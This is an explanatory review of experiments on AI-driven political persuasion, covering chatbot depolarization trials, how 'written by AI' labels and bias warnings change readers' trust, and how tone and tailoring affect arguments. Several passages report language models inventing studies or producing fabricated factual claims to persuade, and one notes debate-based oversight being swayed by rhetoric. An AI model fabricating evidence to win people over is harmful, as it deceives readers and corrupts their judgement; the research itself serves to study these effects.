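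The persuading chatbot moved people 0.39 scale points closer to the middle than the comparison chatbot did. Most people in both groups didn't change their answer, so the average reflects larger moves by a minority. The comparison chatbot's validation could account for part of the difference, but probably not all. The average gap between liberals and conservatives fell by 15 per cent in the persuading chatbot's group and didn't change in the other. About a month later, Walter asked the question again in a survey disguised as an unrelated study, and the difference between the groups was still significant among the 70 per cent who replied.

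The second trial asked whether the United States should reduce immigration. It compared three ways of presenting the same ten arguments, five for each side:

| Format | People | Change towards the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 287 | significant (p = .016) |
| Conversation with a person from the other side | 283 | not significant (p = .143) |
| Page listing all the arguments | 277 | significant (p < .001) |

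Of the three formats, only the page guaranteed that people would see both sides in full, and it produced the largest change. But the differences between formats weren't significant, so the page may be no better than the conversations. According to the abstract, all three formats reduced polarization, which overstates the result for the human conversations.

It may overstate the effects of the other two as well. Walter included a comparison group in the first trial because careless answers can look like changes of opinion, but in the second trial every group received arguments. Since everyone began away from the middle, careless second answers would on average have been closer to the middle.

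People enjoyed talking to the AI most and felt it dealt best with their concerns, but neither predicted opinion change once Walter controlled for trust and learning. The AI used a median of five arguments per conversation, compared with three for people. In the AI conversations, each additional argument was associated with slightly less movement towards the middle. Walter suggests that the extra arguments added little new information and put people off. Another possibility is that stubborn people made the AI keep arguing.

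The human persuaders were ordinary participants who could earn a $1 bonus, so matching them is a much lower standard than beating the elite debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Each persuader had also started on the opposite side from their partner, so they weren't neutral. After trying to persuade their partner to be moderate, the persuaders had themselves moved 0.12 scale points towards the middle.

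Movement to the middle isn't evidence of better judgement. Judged that way, arguments would succeed if they weakened a strong view on immigration that someone held for excellent reasons, and fail if they moved someone from a poorly supported moderate view to a well-supported strong one. More moderate opinions also didn't always go with people saying they understood the other side better. In the Ukraine trial, people who had talked to the persuading chatbot said they understood the other side better than the comparison group did. In the immigration trial, people who read the page moved towards the middle on average, but said they understood the other side less well than before.

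## Telling readers that an AI wrote the argument, and the tone it takes

Suppose the border-wall reader learns that a language model wrote the argument. She may trust it more because a machine has nothing to gain from a wall, or less because she has heard that chatbots make things up. An experimenter can test this by giving everyone the same text and telling some readers, chosen at random, that an AI wrote it and others that a person did. Only the stated author differs, so the label must have caused any reliable difference between the groups.

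Comparing AI writing with human writing doesn't isolate the effect of the label, even when the labels are honest, because the writing differs too. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns* describes a study in which Karinshak and colleagues showed people pro-vaccination messages written by an AI and by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). People preferred the AI's messages when they didn't know the source and the CDC's when they did. If the researchers had tested only labelled messages, they couldn't have told whether people disliked the AI's writing or just the fact that an AI had written it.

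Asking people to guess the author also doesn't show whether believing it was an AI makes them easier to persuade. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who thought they had debated an AI moved further towards their opponent's view than people who thought they had debated a human. They may have trusted an AI more, or people who had lost the argument may have preferred to think that a machine had beaten them.

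Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, had the same difficulty. They asked people to rate the reasoning in an AI-written text and a human-written text on the same topic, without saying which was which. At least 90 per cent correctly guessed which text was the AI's, and on average people rated it lower. Those who preferred the AI's text praised its evidence, including studies that the AI had invented. Those who preferred the human text complained that the AI's text lacked evidence and reasoning.

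Cun and colleagues conclude that people's existing views of AI reasoning influenced their ratings. That is plausible, but finding the AI's text weak could also have lowered people's opinion of AI reasoning. The experiment used only one human text and one AI text, so the human text may simply have been better. It does show that readers may be able to tell whether an AI wrote a text even without a label.

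### Opposing arguments attributed to an AI

*Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) reports four experiments with about 2,100 people in total. The full paper is *How AI sources can increase openness to opposing views*. Everyone read an argument against their own position, and the researchers varied only its stated author.

The first two experiments, with 457 and 449 people, used an argument about universal healthcare. Lu and colleagues attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a human, who was another participant in one experiment and an expert in the other. These are the average ratings of the source:

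| Rating | ChatGPT | Another participant | ChatGPT | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 4.14 | 4.64 | 4.21 | 5.06 |
| Informative | 6.16 | 5.30 | 6.35 | 5.82 |
| Trying to persuade | 5.17 | 5.59 | 5.26 | 6.54 |

All six differences were statistically significant. People thought ChatGPT was more informative even than the expert, but the largest gap was in how much they thought each was trying to persuade them. ChatGPT had the advantage of seeming less intent on persuasion, though people still thought it was trying to persuade them to some extent.

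In the third experiment, 529 people read an argument about vaccination attributed to either Google's chatbot Bard or a social media influencer. Those who thought it came from Bard said they were more receptive to the opposing position, more willing to share the message and more likely to look for further information (p < .001 for each). In the fourth, 665 people read an argument about gun control attributed to either Google's model PaLM 2 or an advocacy group. The AI label again made people more receptive. People who saw it also felt slightly warmer towards the other side, averaging 40.5 on a "feeling thermometer", compared with 36.0 among those who saw the advocacy group label (p = .02).

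Based on a statistical analysis of the vaccination experiment, Lu and colleagues attribute the effect to the three perceptions in the table. But they randomly assigned the author, not the perceptions, so someone who came to like the message for another reason might then have described its author as unbiased.

The choice of human authors is a bigger limitation. People expect influencers and advocacy groups to have an agenda, so those labels may have put readers off even if the AI label attracted no one. A group that saw no label would have helped separate these effects.

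The experiments also used only arguments that people disagreed with. If an AI label raised people's ratings of arguments they agreed with just as much, the gap between supporters and opponents would stay the same. Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* describes separate experiments by Robb Willer's team in which AI-written messages had their strongest effect on people who already supported the policy, so AI arguments that people agree with can matter too.

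Being more receptive isn't necessarily good. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, supporters of vaccines read a case against vaccination, so the AI label may have made them more open to a bad argument. Tormala warns that the same reaction could help misinformation spread.

### When the label changes nothing

A reader can feel more open to an argument without changing her opinion. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) measured opinion change in 1,601 Americans. Everyone read an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers had corrected any factual errors in the messages. They told one group that an expert AI model wrote the message, told another that a human policy expert wrote it, and didn't tell a third group who wrote it.

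On average, the messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label (95 per cent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so it could have altered the message's effect by about a fifth at most. Opinion change also didn't differ significantly between the AI and human expert labels, and neither did people's ratings of the message's accuracy. Disbelief can't explain the result, since 92 per cent of people who saw a label believed it. Older people seemed to respond less well to the AI label than to the human one (p = .044).

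Lu and colleagues chose divisive topics, whereas Gallegos and colleagues avoided them. A reader with no strong view on student athletes has little reason to suspect a human expert's motives, so attributing the argument to an AI has less of an advantage. Gallegos and colleagues also described both the AI and the human author as experts, and that expertise may have mattered more to readers than whether the author was human. They collected their data in 2024, and people's impressions of AI may have changed since then.

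Telling readers that an AI wrote an argument could even make it less persuasive. According to the full title of *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, the chatbots worked "not because of but despite being perceived as AI". The paper explains that researchers might expect the label to help because being corrected by a person is embarrassing, and people don't worry about what a computer thinks of them.

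### Noticing bad reasoning

*Label Over Logic* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a label helps people tell good arguments from bad ones, which the evidence above doesn't show. Each of 505 Americans read 32 comments on news stories, and half of the comments contained a fallacy. In one of those, the writer argued that people should stick with tradition because fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal. The researchers chose fairly neutral topics and showed each person one of four author labels or no label. People rated each comment's logical accuracy from 1 to 5.

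| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Written by human | 3.35 |
| Written by human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Written by AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Written by AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

People marked down bad reasoning less when they thought a human was mainly responsible for it. Sound comments scored about 3.84 whatever the label, so people weren't favoring human authors in general.

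People were at least as critical of fallacies when they saw no label as when they saw an AI label. The "human" labels made them less critical. One of those labels was accurate, because humans had written all the comments with AI assistance, yet people who saw it missed more of the bad reasoning than people who saw no label.

The human labels also raised trust in the commenter. Nahar and colleagues asked about trust after the 32 comments, so the label may have made people trusting and therefore less careful, or people may have trusted the commenter because they had overlooked the fallacies. People who saw a human label finished about three minutes sooner, or roughly six seconds per comment, which is consistent with their checking less. They were about as confident in their ratings as everyone else.

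Labelling a news comment as written by a human raised ratings of fallacies by almost a full point on a five-point scale. This effect is surprisingly large, since readers might well assume that a human wrote an unlabelled comment. Perhaps readers now take the label as a mark of quality because it implies that the alternative was AI. Another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on a difference of this size.

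Three language models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the same comments, and the labels made little difference to their ratings. But the models separated sound comments from fallacious ones less sharply than people who saw no label. The gap between the average ratings of sound and fallacious comments was 1.24 points for Gemini, the best of the three models, and about 1.4 for those people.

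Nahar and colleagues' results are compatible with Lu and colleagues'. An AI label can reduce the suspicion that readers already feel toward a political opponent's argument. Readers have no such suspicion of a stranger's comment about password security, and a human label apparently makes them even more trusting. Lu and colleagues measured readers' attitudes to the source and the opposing side, which can improve whether or not readers notice a flaw in the argument. Neither experiment included both fallacies and strong prior beliefs, so we don't know whether an AI label would make a committed opponent of the wall fairer to good arguments for it or just less critical of bad ones.

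### Warning readers that the model is against them

An AI's advantage with political opponents depends on its seeming neutral. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested what happens when it seems politically biased. Their 2,144 American participants all held at least one view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person had a short conversation with GPT-4.1, which tried to persuade them of the economists' view. The researchers instructed the model not to make up evidence.

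Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no message. Another quarter read a general warning that AI systems can be biased. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other political side, so Republicans read about progressive websites and Democrats about conservative ones. For half of these people, the researchers strengthened the warning with accurate information about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from the other party. Republicans read that he had donated to Joe Biden's campaign, and Democrats that he had donated to Donald Trump's inaugural fund.

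The table shows how far agreement with the misconception fell, on a scale from 0 to 4. The figure for the general warning comes from the regression estimates in the preprint.

| Message before the conversation | Average fall | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | |
| General warning about bias | about 1.17 | about 2% |
| Light warning of bias against the reader's party | 0.93 | 23% |
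| Heavy warning of bias against the reader's party | 0.86 | 28% |

The 28 per cent reduction has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 16 to 40 per cent. Among people who had held the misconception strongly, 34 per cent of those who saw no message completely reversed their view, compared with 22 per cent of those who saw the heavy warning.

The true reduction in persuasion may be larger, because careless answers may account for some of the fall in each group, as in Walter's immigration trial. If carelessness accounted for 0.3 points in every group, real persuasion fell by 38 per cent, from 0.90 to 0.56 points. A group that had no conversation about the misconception would have shown how much carelessness contributed.

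The general warning that AI can be biased had little effect, but people did react when the bias was against their own side. Democrats and Republicans didn't differ significantly in this, and both became more likely to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The researchers had made the same model look biased against either party by choosing which facts to mention.

This lets political identity influence the judgement again, through the argument's source rather than its conclusion. The warnings also worked on people whose misconception went against their party's usual position, such as Republicans who favoured rent control. These people had no party position on rents to defend, so they seem to have resisted the argument because it came from the other side.

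Discounting a slanted source can be reasonable, as the earlier calculation about reliable and unreliable sources showed. DiGiuseppe and Robison think partisan motives were involved, because people who saw the heavy warning wrote more and argued back more. They measured how much people argued back by having another model compare pairs of transcripts and pick the more argumentative one. However, a reader who took the warning seriously and checked each claim would probably also write more and object more often.

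If the warning made readers more careful rather than just stubborn, they would resist false claims more than true ones, instead of resisting both equally. To test this, researchers would need conversations in which the model argued for something false. In this experiment the model always argued for the economists' view, so the results can show under-trust but not whether the warning would also protect people from over-trust.

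*Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* provides clearer evidence that people use information about an AI selectively. Participants read misinformation about gun control and then a correction from an automated fact-checker. When they learned that the system wasn't very accurate, their existing stance more strongly influenced whether they still believed the misinformation. They seem to have used the system's poor record as a reason to dismiss corrections they disliked. Telling readers about a model's error rate could therefore widen the gap between the two sides, even if the information is true and everyone receives it.

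For the same reason, Lu and colleagues' results may not last. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, most people who saw no warning had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics, but Republicans were already more likely than Democrats to think it was biased against them. If more people come to associate particular models with one party, readers will interpret "an AI wrote this" in different ways.

### Rude and polite arguments

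A model's tone can also affect how people see it. Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, asked people in the United States and Britain to describe their position on the political issue that mattered most to them. GPT-4 then wrote a counterargument in the style of a social media reply. The researchers randomly varied whether the reply relied on evidence or emotion, was respectful, and showed willingness to compromise. They also varied whether its supposed author belonged to the reader's party, the opposing party or neither. They ran the experiment in July and August 2023, so it provides little evidence about what current models can do, but the results concern how people react to manners.

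The researchers analysed replies from 3,303 people. They called a reply high-quality if it gave a properly explained reason or showed willingness to compromise, and was neither disrespectful nor a partisan attack. A respectful counterargument was 9 percentage points more likely to get such a reply than a disrespectful one. Using evidence in the counterargument added 6 points, and showing willingness to compromise added 5. When the counterargument had all the favourable features, including no mention of a party, an estimated 47 per cent of replies were high-quality, compared with 24 per cent without them.

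Evidence and respect also made people more open to other views on the issue. But none of the features significantly affected people's positions or how certain they were of them. Because everyone received a counterargument, this result shows that the polite ones worked no better than the rude ones, not that counterarguments had no effect. People may also have been unlikely to change their positions because they had chosen the issues they cared about most.

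Tone did affect how people rated the quality of the arguments. They rated disrespectful arguments as weaker and their authors as less well informed. They rated an argument more highly if its author was willing to compromise, although this added nothing to the case itself. In an experiment on confirmation bias, if the argument for one side is slightly ruder, its lower ratings could therefore be mistaken for bias against that side's conclusion. The same problem arises when researchers compare a chatbot's polite prose with people's online comments.

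The supposed author's party made little difference to how people rated the argument, which seems to conflict with DiGiuseppe and Robison's result. Party may have mattered little because it is only a clue to what a stranger thinks, and these readers could already see what the author thought. A warning about slanted training data, by contrast, gives readers a reason to doubt claims they can't check.

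### Tailored messages and conversations

Persuasive style can also mean the method a model uses to make its case. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared four methods in two experiments, one about immigration and the other about what schools should teach. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, gives the total as nearly 3,700 Americans. A language model argued against each person's opinion in one of these ways:

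- a single paragraph written for anyone who held that opinion
- a message tailored to the person's age, politics and other details
- a debate lasting six turns
- a "motivational interview", in which the model asked questions meant to help people persuade themselves

Opinions moved by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points towards the model's side. Neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the single paragraph, and the motivational interview was often the least effective. Argyle and colleagues checked that the main claims were the same in all four versions, so the study compared ways of delivering the same material. People rarely gained respect for their political opponents, even when their own opinions became more moderate.

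In *Depolarization Through Conversations with AI* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026), chatbots with different communication styles argued against people's most polarised opinions. Across two experiments with 1,035 people, these opinions became less extreme.

The amount of information in a message seems to matter more than how well the message fits the reader. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes experiments in which 76,977 people talked to one of 19 models. The researchers tested various instructions for the models, including eight persuasion strategies. Petrova (2025) reports on this work and a second large study in *AI can change political opinions*, and attributes the models' influence to the number of factual claims they produced, some of them fabricated, rather than to tailoring.

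Most of these experiments on tone and method measured opinions. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured verdicts on questions with a correct answer. Rhetorical presentation shifted the verdicts of 369 judges towards whichever side used it, by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).
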